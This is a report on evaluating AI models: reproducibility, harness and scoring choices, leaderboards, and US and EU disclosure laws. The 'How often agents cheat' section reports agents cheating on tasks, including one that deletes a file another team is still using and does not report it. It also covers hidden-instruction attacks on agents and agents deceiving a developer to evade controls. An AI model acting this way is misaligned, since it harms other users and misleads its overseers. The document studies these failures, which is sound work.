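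A structured argument may also omit the chance that the whole argument is wrong. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating. In August, it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" to allow for uncertainty. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

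A risk estimate should include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is badly wrong and the risk is really 20%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

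## What makes a published evaluation reproducible?

Suppose a university lab doubts the developer's report that the model broke into 62% of the 200 practice servers. The lab could run the developer's code on the same model (a rerun). It could write its own version of the test from the description in the system card (a rebuild). Or it could set up new servers with other flaws of the same kind and see whether the model still breaks into about 62% of them (a fresh test). People use "reproducible" for results that pass any of these checks, but each check needs different information and catches different mistakes.

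A rerun catches slips such as a wrong setting or a miscounted total, but it repeats any flaw in the code. When Reflection AI's software failed to read answers that contained a stray dollar sign, a rerun would have missed the same answers. A rebuild would probably have exposed the fault, because another programmer is unlikely to write the same bug. A fresh test is the strongest check because it measures what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy. But if the model breaks into only 45% of the new servers, the lab can't tell whether the developer made a mistake or the new servers are harder.

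| | What an outsider needs | If the test is private | If the model is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The code, questions and settings, and the exact versions of the model and autograder | Impossible | Impossible |
| Rebuild | A full description of the test, the questions and access to the model | Possible only roughly, with substitute questions | Possible only on other models, which checks the test but not the score |
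| Fresh test | A precise claim about what the model can do, and access to the model | Possible | Impossible |

A private model here means one that outsiders can't use at all, such as the version without refusal training. If a company doesn't release the weights but sells access through an API, outsiders can attempt all three checks for as long as the company serves the same version. For many tests of dangerous abilities, outsiders can't do any of the three, because both the questions and the tested model are private. STREAM's criteria on method cover much of the information needed to rebuild a test.

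### Why a second run gives a different score

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so its answers differ from run to run. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but some variation remains. One reason is that providers process many requests together and the grouping can affect the output, according to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes.

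The model itself may also have changed, since a company can update it without changing its name or serve a version that is cheaper to run. The network warns about compressed weights, shorter limits on input and faults in the software that runs the model, all of which are hard to detect from a total score. It advises evaluators to try two to five questions first and compare the results with published scores. A set that small might reveal a broken setup, but not a drop in the score from 80% to 70%. Once a company retires a closed model, outsiders can't rerun any evaluation on it.

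The right answer to a test question sometimes changes. ISED gives the example of a test that asks who the current prime minister of Canada is. Evaluations of agents that browse the web have the same problem on a larger scale, because pages change or disappear and the agents' tools are updated.

A new autograder can change the score even if the model's answers stay the same. In the earlier example, an autograder that accepted 10% of the wrong answers turned a true score of 30% into 35.5%. If a newer one accepted only 5% of them, the score would be 32%. A developer that saved the answers can grade them with both autograders to find out how much of a difference in scores comes from the grading.

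Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises its researchers' tests of agents based on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five runs of each task. Under identical conditions, the same agent frequently got different results on the same task. Agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when the instructions were harmlessly reworded. Between early 2024 and late 2025, newly released models became steadily more accurate but only marginally more reliable.

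A total score can hide this inconsistency. For example, two agents might each solve 70% of 200 tasks, one by solving the same 140 every time and the other by having a 70% chance on each task. The second agent would get the same result on a given task in two runs only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). It would solve only about 34 of the tasks in all of five runs (0.7⁵ ≈ 17%), although its total would usually stay within a few points of 70%. The Princeton researchers point out that a developer can work on the first agent's fixed failures, while the second may fail on any task. Readers can tell the two apart only if the developer reports how results on each task varied between runs.

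### Official guidance, much of it still in draft

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three stages: evaluators define their objectives and select benchmarks, then build and run the test, and finally analyse and report the results. The reporting stage matters most to someone who wants to repeat the test. According to a comment from Princeton researchers, the guide recommends that evaluators share details and data, consider publishing results for each question, and qualify their claims, and it treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers want NIST to call transcripts a prerequisite for judging the safety of agents.

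The July guide builds on AI 800-2 and gives more specific instructions to outside evaluators. It tells them to number each version of a test, so that anyone can trace a score to the version that produced it, and to use separate questions for improving the prompts and for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. On the intrusion benchmark, that would leave 40 to 60 of the 200 servers for the final score and widen its margin of error from about 7 points to between 12 and 15. With a test this short, the developer would do better to tune on a few extra practice servers and keep all 200 for the score.

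The guide doesn't cover red teaming, uplift studies or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. This leaves out much of the evidence that matters most in a system card. NIST has begun to fill the gap on uplift studies. On 24 November 2026, it requested comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is now also part of the centre's name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

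Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026), describes four stages through which an organisation turns its own objectives into a set of tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The finished assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. A hospital and a bank could follow the method correctly and end up with very different assessments, which suits them but doesn't give readers a standard form to expect.

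ISED mentions a template for evaluation reports by the US centre. AI 200-2 is probably not that template, because it covers test design rather than report format, and ISED's post seems to predate it. NIST's draft on AI documentation, AI 300-1, is not clearly linked to ISED's remark either. Adopting that draft is voluntary, but developers may claim to conform only if they meet its requirements.

NIST appears not to have finalized AI 800-2 or AI 200-2 by late November 2026. The comment periods ended on 31 March and 6 October, and the network's July guide still links to the first public draft of AI 800-2. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network has completed its own guide. A developer that claims to follow any of these documents should give the version and date.

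### A record that software can read

A careful description in prose helps someone who wants to repeat one test. To search or compare thousands of results, software needs the same facts in the same fields every time. Every Eval Ever, a shared format and data store that launched in February 2026, provides such fields for test runs. It can convert the output of common testing software, so evaluators don't have to type everything in again. A simplified record for the intrusion benchmark, with some field names from Every Eval Ever, could look like this:

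```
model:                   clinic-model-2026-08-01 (no refusal training)
provider:                developer's own servers
evaluator_relationship:  first-party
benchmark:               practice-servers v1.0.0
split:                   all 200 servers
metric:                  pass@1
score:                   0.62
interval_95:             0.55 to 0.68
temperature:             1.0
max_tokens:              16000
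prompt_template:         prompts/intrusion-06.txt
harness:                 in-house, commit 9f3c2ab
eval_limits:             300 commands or 2 hours
judge:                   [named model and version]
run_purpose:             final test
logs:                    [address, or who holds them]
```

The first two fields identify the exact model and who served it. The relationship field shows whether the test was run by the developer (first-party), an outsider (third-party) or both together (collaborative).

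The next three fields specify the questions and scoring rule behind the score and its interval. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The number is actually the model's accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of MATH-500, in a collection compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. Someone who tried to repeat the result on all of MATH would be running a different test.

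The fields from temperature to limits contain the information needed to rerun the evaluation, and the commit code identifies the exact version of the software. The judge is the autograder. The purpose field distinguishes the final test from trial runs, and the last field gives the location of the evidence.

### Two projects with almost the same name

In November 2025, Dhar and colleagues proposed EvalCards, a framework for briefly summarizing one model's evaluations. They reviewed 68 papers about reporting and grouped the problems under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. A card should be easy to write, read and find, and it should come with a procedure for challenging its claims. Their completed cards show how much information is missing from published material. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base gives scores on 11 capability tests but has no metric for six of them.

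Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, is a working system that covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. It combines records from Every Eval Ever with automatically generated benchmark descriptions and basic model data. The EvalEval Coalition, the research community behind it, leaves a field blank if a developer published nothing. Each record has a link for reporting errors.

In published evaluation records, most of the fields needed for a rerun are blank. *Evaluation Cards* checks for only a few of them: the temperature and the output limit, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one of these fields. The output limit is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The plan and limits fields are empty for every agent result. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the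 developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers' contained none.

Developers may have published more than these records contain. Software copied some of the records from leaderboards, so a temperature given in the appendix of a system card may never have reached them. The typical benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, but this figure may also understate what has been published. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching automatic description, and the lack of one is enough to leave a large group of fields empty for the rest. However, the check is lenient in that it ignores hardware and random seeds (the starting numbers that let software repeat the same random choices), so a result with every required field could still be impossible to rerun exactly.

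Independent repetition is also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these (51.9%). Some of these differences are probably noise, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. The inconsistent agent with a 70% chance on every task would get scores more than five points apart on two runs about a quarter of the time. Other differences may come from the prompts or settings, but readers often can't check because so many fields are blank.

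### Cheaper substitutes for a full rerun

Repeating an evaluation in full can be expensive. If each of the 200 practice servers takes up to two hours, one run takes up to 400 machine-hours and five runs take up to 2,000, excluding the cost of the model. A small developer could fairly object that requiring five runs would favour its largest competitors. The network leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice, and what evaluators with little money should do first.

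Complete logs are the easiest substitute to provide, because testing software can save them during the run. The network wants evaluators to keep everything the model received, wrote and did, a separate log of the autograder's work, and the settings and code version. Someone with these files can recount the score or re-mark the answers without paying for another run, but can't tell whether the model would do the same again. If each run is labelled with its purpose, readers can also check whether the published score came from the only final test or the best of several.

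If the full logs are too large or sensitive to publish, a developer can release a random sample of transcripts. A sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one transcript with a fault that affects one in ten, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects one in a hundred. The developer has to draw the sample at random and disclose its size, or readers may suspect that it chose favorable transcripts. In the Princeton study, transcripts from a customer service benchmark showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which the final scores had not revealed.

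A rerun on part of the test costs more than either, but it does check whether the model behaves the same way again. For the intrusion benchmark, the developer could write:

> We saved full logs of all 200 attempts, and [named institute] holds a copy. In October, a second team picked 50 of the servers at random and reran the attempts on them with the same model version and code. The model broke into 29 of them, compared with 31 of the same 50 in the first run. Six results changed from success to failure and four from failure to success.

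The score on these servers fell by 4 points, with a 95% interval from a 16-point drop to an 8-point rise. For a quarter of the cost, the developer has shown that a large error in the original run is unlikely, though a difference of five points could easily go unnoticed.

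## When can the scores of different models be compared?

The clinic model broke into 62% of the 200 practice servers. Suppose a rival company reports 60% for its own model on a benchmark of the same name. A gap of two points could easily be chance, but readers should first ask whether the two companies ran the same test. A fair comparison needs the same questions, scoring rule, harness, tools, budget (in tokens or money), number of tries, safeguards and test date. In the invented results below, the developer tests both models itself and changes one condition at a time:

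| Condition | Clinic model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 62% | 60% |
| Questions: only the 140 servers whose flaws nobody had discussed online | 54% | 60% |
| Scoring rule: a break-in counts without instructions for a beginner | 66% | 71% |
| Harness: summarises early steps instead of deleting them | 63% | 70% |
| Tools: a web browser as well | 70% | 74% |
| Budget: 1,200 commands and eight hours | 64.5% | 69% |
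| Tries: best of ten | 78% | 84% |
| Safeguards: refusal training on | 22% | 35% |
| Date: two months later, under the same model names | 62% | 65% |

The rival overtakes the clinic model in every row, for a different reason each time. It has memorized fewer old flaws from its training data, and it explains its attacks badly. It does worse when the harness deletes its early steps, and it searches the web well. It works slowly, its results vary more between tries, and it refuses less often. In the last row, its company has updated it. The developer could publish whichever row suited it without reporting an incorrect number.

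The comparison is less reliable if the models are tested under different conditions. Comparing the clinic model's 22% with refusal training to the rival's 60% without it would make the clinic model look far less dangerous, even though it is slightly better at breaking in.

Some published tables compare scores obtained under different conditions, often disclosed in footnotes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of recent browser flaws. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, but a footnote attributes Sol's low score to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. Sol scored 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits, which reduces the ratio of Astra's score to Sol's from about seven to a little over three. On the main part of FrontierCode, a programming test, Astra scored 53.3%, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 53.5%. These scores are so close that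 a difference in instructions could change their order. Astra was given an extra instruction to avoid needless test files and complexity, and the footnote mentions no such instruction for the other two models.

### Finished tasks and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The evaluation software checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It then calculates the share of tasks the agent completed in full and a partial-credit score, which is the average share of points the agent earned.

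The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for Astra is not directly comparable with the 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the paper. Astra's score is partial credit on a subset of tasks that work offline, in an August release. The score for Opus 4.8 is the share of all 108 tasks in the June release that it fully completed. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% in partial credit, but that score is not quite comparable with Astra's either, because the subset and release differ. The fair comparison on OpenAI's page is between Astra and Opus 5, which scored 70.2%, 2.4 points lower, under the same rule and on the same subset and release.

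The two scores can differ this much because one mistake spoils a whole task. If an agent passes each of 27 checkpoints with a 95% chance, independently, it earns 95% in partial credit but completes only about 25% of the tasks (0.95²⁷). The choice of score can also change the order. Three agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could take several actions per step:

| Agent | Completed | Partial credit | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
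|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.4 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.6 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.5 | $196 |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completes clearly fewer tasks. The last column divides the cost of an attempt by the share of tasks completed, and the result is highest for Opus 4.8. A company that has to check every result by hand may still prefer Opus 4.8, because the calculation leaves out the cost of finding the failures.

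Scores also depend on whether a model may take several actions per step. When Opus 4.7 could take only one, it completed 13.9% of the 108 tasks, one task more than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 always groups its actions, so that comparison puts Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a run on the June release that differs in still more ways. Its agent could type system commands, whereas the main official results typically come from agents that only click and type on the screen. Qwen3.7-Plus, the model that ran the agent, also played the simulated user who answers the agent's questions and marked the parts of the work that need judgement. In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. Model judgement supplies only about 12% of the total score, which limits the effect of any bias the model has towards its own work, but a reader could not attribute a higher score in this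 run to the harness alone.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra on games it does not publish, with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" uses the context management that the model's maker designed. For Astra, this preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, a step called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort:

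| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

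Astra's best scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, come from different effort levels. The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort, and it costs less at every level. Changing the effort level changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter. Astra scored higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

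The comparison that spread after the launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the site's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without a warning. OpenAI prints both numbers in one row, next to 30.2% for Opus 5, and its footnote about the harness applies only to Astra. If the row used Astra's standard score of 62.7%, Astra would still lead, but its advantage over Opus 5 would fall from about 70 points to about 32.

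### Should every model use the same harness?

OpenAI had objected to ARC-AGI-3's harness in July, before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

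A plain harness can hurt some models more than others, even though it is usually defended as making a model's weaknesses easier to see and giving no company special treatment. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it may hurt them more than models trained differently. Sol's low score was a real result under those conditions, but a poor guide to how well it would work for customers in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

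OpenAI recommends comparing models using the settings it deploys in its own products. A fair comparison would also run rivals' models with their makers' settings, but the scores would then measure engineering as well. A company with more engineers, or more interest in a particular benchmark, could raise its score without changing the model. Extra tools make it even harder to separate the model's contribution from the engineering. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, where the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. The people in the human baseline had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

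The right harness depends on the question. A researcher comparing how well two models learn new rules needs scores from a common harness, while a buyer needs scores from the harness that comes with the product. In a risk assessment, the highest credible score matters most, because a capable attacker would not choose the weaker setup. If the developer of the clinic model tested it only with a plain harness that understates its ability, the developer could wrongly conclude that the model is below the 70% cutoff.

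ARC Prize now plans to publish both results, clearly labelled. This seems best, provided the cost appears beside each score. Without the cost, a reader might assume that Astra's higher score took more computing, when it took less. Readers could also compare the two scores to see how much each model depends on its setup, but only once every leading model has both. OpenAI's row has no result for Opus 5 with Anthropic's own context management, so readers can't tell whether Opus 5 would have gained as much as Astra did.

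### Who can test everyone's models?

An outside organisation can run every model under the same conditions, as ARC Prize does with its standard harness. Such an organisation has no model of its own to promote, but it may depend on developers for access or income. NPR reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence. *Evaluation Cards* found that scores are rarely measured a second time, so readers usually can't see how much a score depends on who ran the test.

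Developers can also test each other's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the findings in August. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more false answers. Anthropic's models would therefore rank higher if only false answers were counted, but might not if correct answers were counted instead.

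Such exchanges test each company's models with an evaluation that the company did not design. But the tester knows its own models better and may have trouble getting useful answers from a rival's. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science tests in its Astra comparison because the two models refused most of the questions. For one cybersecurity test, it used scores from Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Using Mythos is a sensible way to compare ability, but the result is listed under Fable's name and doesn't reflect what Fable's users get.

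Government institutes can pool their staff and access. In 2024, American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A later joint test in ten languages drew on speakers from several countries but covered only two models.

### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site that has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes the tests, runs new releases on them and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Not every model has been run on every test. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so comparing their average scores would mean comparing results from different sets of tests.

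*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this. Twenty models have a score, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

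GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Three other OpenAI models had the next-lowest scores, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. The older Opus 5 scored 14.1%, and the Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just above that range but has its own interval, so the order of the two models is somewhat uncertain. The order of Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clear from these figures. Because every model was tested on the same scenarios, a paired comparison could settle some of the closer cases.

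The models rank differently on another test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives Gemini 4 Argon the best result, 2.3%, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the worst, 94.3%. These percentages are the chances that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. Faisal instead describes successful attacks "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which would mean that nearly every attack worked. If the attacks were independent, each would need only about a 17% chance of success for the chance of at least one success in 15 to reach 94.3%.

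The tracker's scores also differ in the number of attempts they cover. For its tests of safeguards against chemical misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. That is lower than Argon's 2.3% on hidden instructions, but 15 independent attempts at 1.4% each would give an attacker a 19% chance of success.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which company made them. In November's contest, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. People adapt their attacks as they go, which is realistic but means that different models face different attacks. A small difference between two models may exist only because one of them faced better attackers.

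Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It publishes the data for each model and environment, so outsiders can check the averages but not the private questions.

### What happens inside an index

An index combines several benchmarks into one number, usually a weighted average:

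index = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … (the weights add up to 1)

When an index combines several scores, the weights can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 92.5 to 84.5. If refusing harmful requests counts for 90% of the index, A scores higher, by 96.1 to 90.5. Whoever builds the index chooses the weights, so a report that quotes an index should give the weights and the separate scores.

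Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that measures this balance by combining four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether common tricks can overcome a model's refusals. Instead of averaging scores, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, much as NIST's regression does for single questions. It can therefore place models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, but its results depend on how well the statistical model fits.

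A new version of an index is in effect a new test. If a model scores 90, 80 and 70 on three benchmarks, its average is 80. If the index replaces the easiest benchmark with one on which the model scores 20, the average drops to 57, although the model hasn't changed. OpenAI reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3 in September, the two models shared first place at 53. A reader who compared Fable's old score with Astra's new one would see a lead of almost 13 points, but the lead was 4.5 points in the old version and zero in the new one. To help readers follow scores across versions, the publisher can run some older models on each new version and publish their old and new scores.

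### Picking the best entry, and training for the test

A leaderboard is unfair if some companies can enter many times and show only their best result, even when all models are tested under identical conditions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

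A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score can benefit from chance alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The versions may really differ, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development, but the published score is still inflated unless the company tests the chosen version again. A leaderboard can limit the problem by disclosing how many versions each company tried and by taking the final score from new votes.

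OpenAI's Astra table uses a milder form of selection, in which each score is the highest that the model reached at any level of effort. OpenAI discloses this, but the scores in one column may still come from different settings.

Once customers and journalists follow a shared benchmark, developers also have a reason to train their models for it, and the score can rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Keeping the questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar tasks. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes for a "race to the top" on safety. The tracker would work as he hopes if developers made their agents more honest in general, but the score would also improve if they trained them only on tasks that resemble the 25 scenarios.

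New questions help to tell these cases apart. OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the older flaws in ExploitBench, against Astra's perfect score. Both models did far worse on the recent browser flaws, though Astra stayed ahead. The drop doesn't prove that the models had memorised the older flaws, because some of the new ones may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. A benchmark's owner could replace a quarter of the questions each year and run a few unchanged older models on the whole set. If a new model beats them by 20 points on the old questions but only by 5 on the new ones, its developer has probably trained it for the test.

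## What must be published, what may be withheld, and who vouches for it?

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so readers have to trust its description of them. They have to place similar trust in developers who leave something out of a system card. How much developers may leave out depends partly on the law. The European Union and three American states have rules on what the largest developers must report, although New York's take effect only in 2027 and Illinois' in 2028.

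### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. New York's RAISE Act copies much of the California law. In January, the New York State Senate (2026) printed an amendment that rewrote the act, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the governor signed it as the final version. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

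The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may comply by following the Code or by other means. A company that signs the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agrees to give the European AI Office a report on each of its models with systemic risk.

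The state columns follow the texts as they stood in July 2026:

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Code's model report is for signatories | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
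| To the public | A summary of the model report, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus risk summaries that software can read and a redacted audit report every year |
| To the government | The model report, normally by release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical incidents within 72 hours; a statement of ownership | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report |
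| What developers may redact for the public | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | As in California | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

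Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), thinks the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), call them a patchwork. Both descriptions are fair. One system card can satisfy all three states' transparency rules if its risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires. But each state requires its own filings, and only Illinois requires an audit.

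Illinois' rule on transparency reports has no later start date of its own, so it seems to apply from 2027. Yet the report must summarise assessments that the developer made under its safety framework, which Illinois doesn't require until 2028. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to have a framework, so the gap may not matter much. Federal law could also replace some of these duties. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and Illinois will let developers comply through federal rules that the state accepts as equivalent.

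### How little the state laws ask for

A system card counts as a transparency report in all three states if it contains the required information. For a developer with revenue of $500 million or less, that information is seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and includes no test results. A larger developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework.

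The laws set no minimum level of detail for these summaries and don't mention the number of questions, margins of error or elicitation. The vague account of the written intrusion test, with its "standard prompting" and a score of 41%, would probably comply. California and Illinois encourage developers to match industry best practice but don't require it.

The laws also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Three kinds of incident count: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The developer of the clinic model would therefore probably not have to report its 62% to anyone. In the earlier estimate, publishing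 the weights led to 200 ransom attacks a year and $30 million in damage, but each attack was a separate incident directed by a person. The laws don't require developers to report results on bias, self-harm or child safety either.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This rule may matter more than the list of required contents. A company that tested a model for help with biological weapons and reported only the score with refusals switched on could violate the rule even if the score was correct.

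The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York originally planned maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million but cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million.

### Reports that only officials see

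Large developers must send each state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, usually every three months. California lets developers set another "reasonable schedule" in writing, but New York's new AI office must agree to any change. Outsiders can't use state public records laws to get these summaries or incident reports. The public will get anonymised incident totals in annual reports, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

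Even officials may not hear about some serious incidents. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face killed or injured nobody and presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so under the state definitions it would count as critical only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A system card that includes such an incident goes beyond what these laws require.

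In the EU, the AI Office receives the model report, which includes the developer's detailed reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the public may get a summary. The regulator may therefore know more about a model than its system card discloses.

### A voluntary accord beside the laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that skipped the audit would not break any law.

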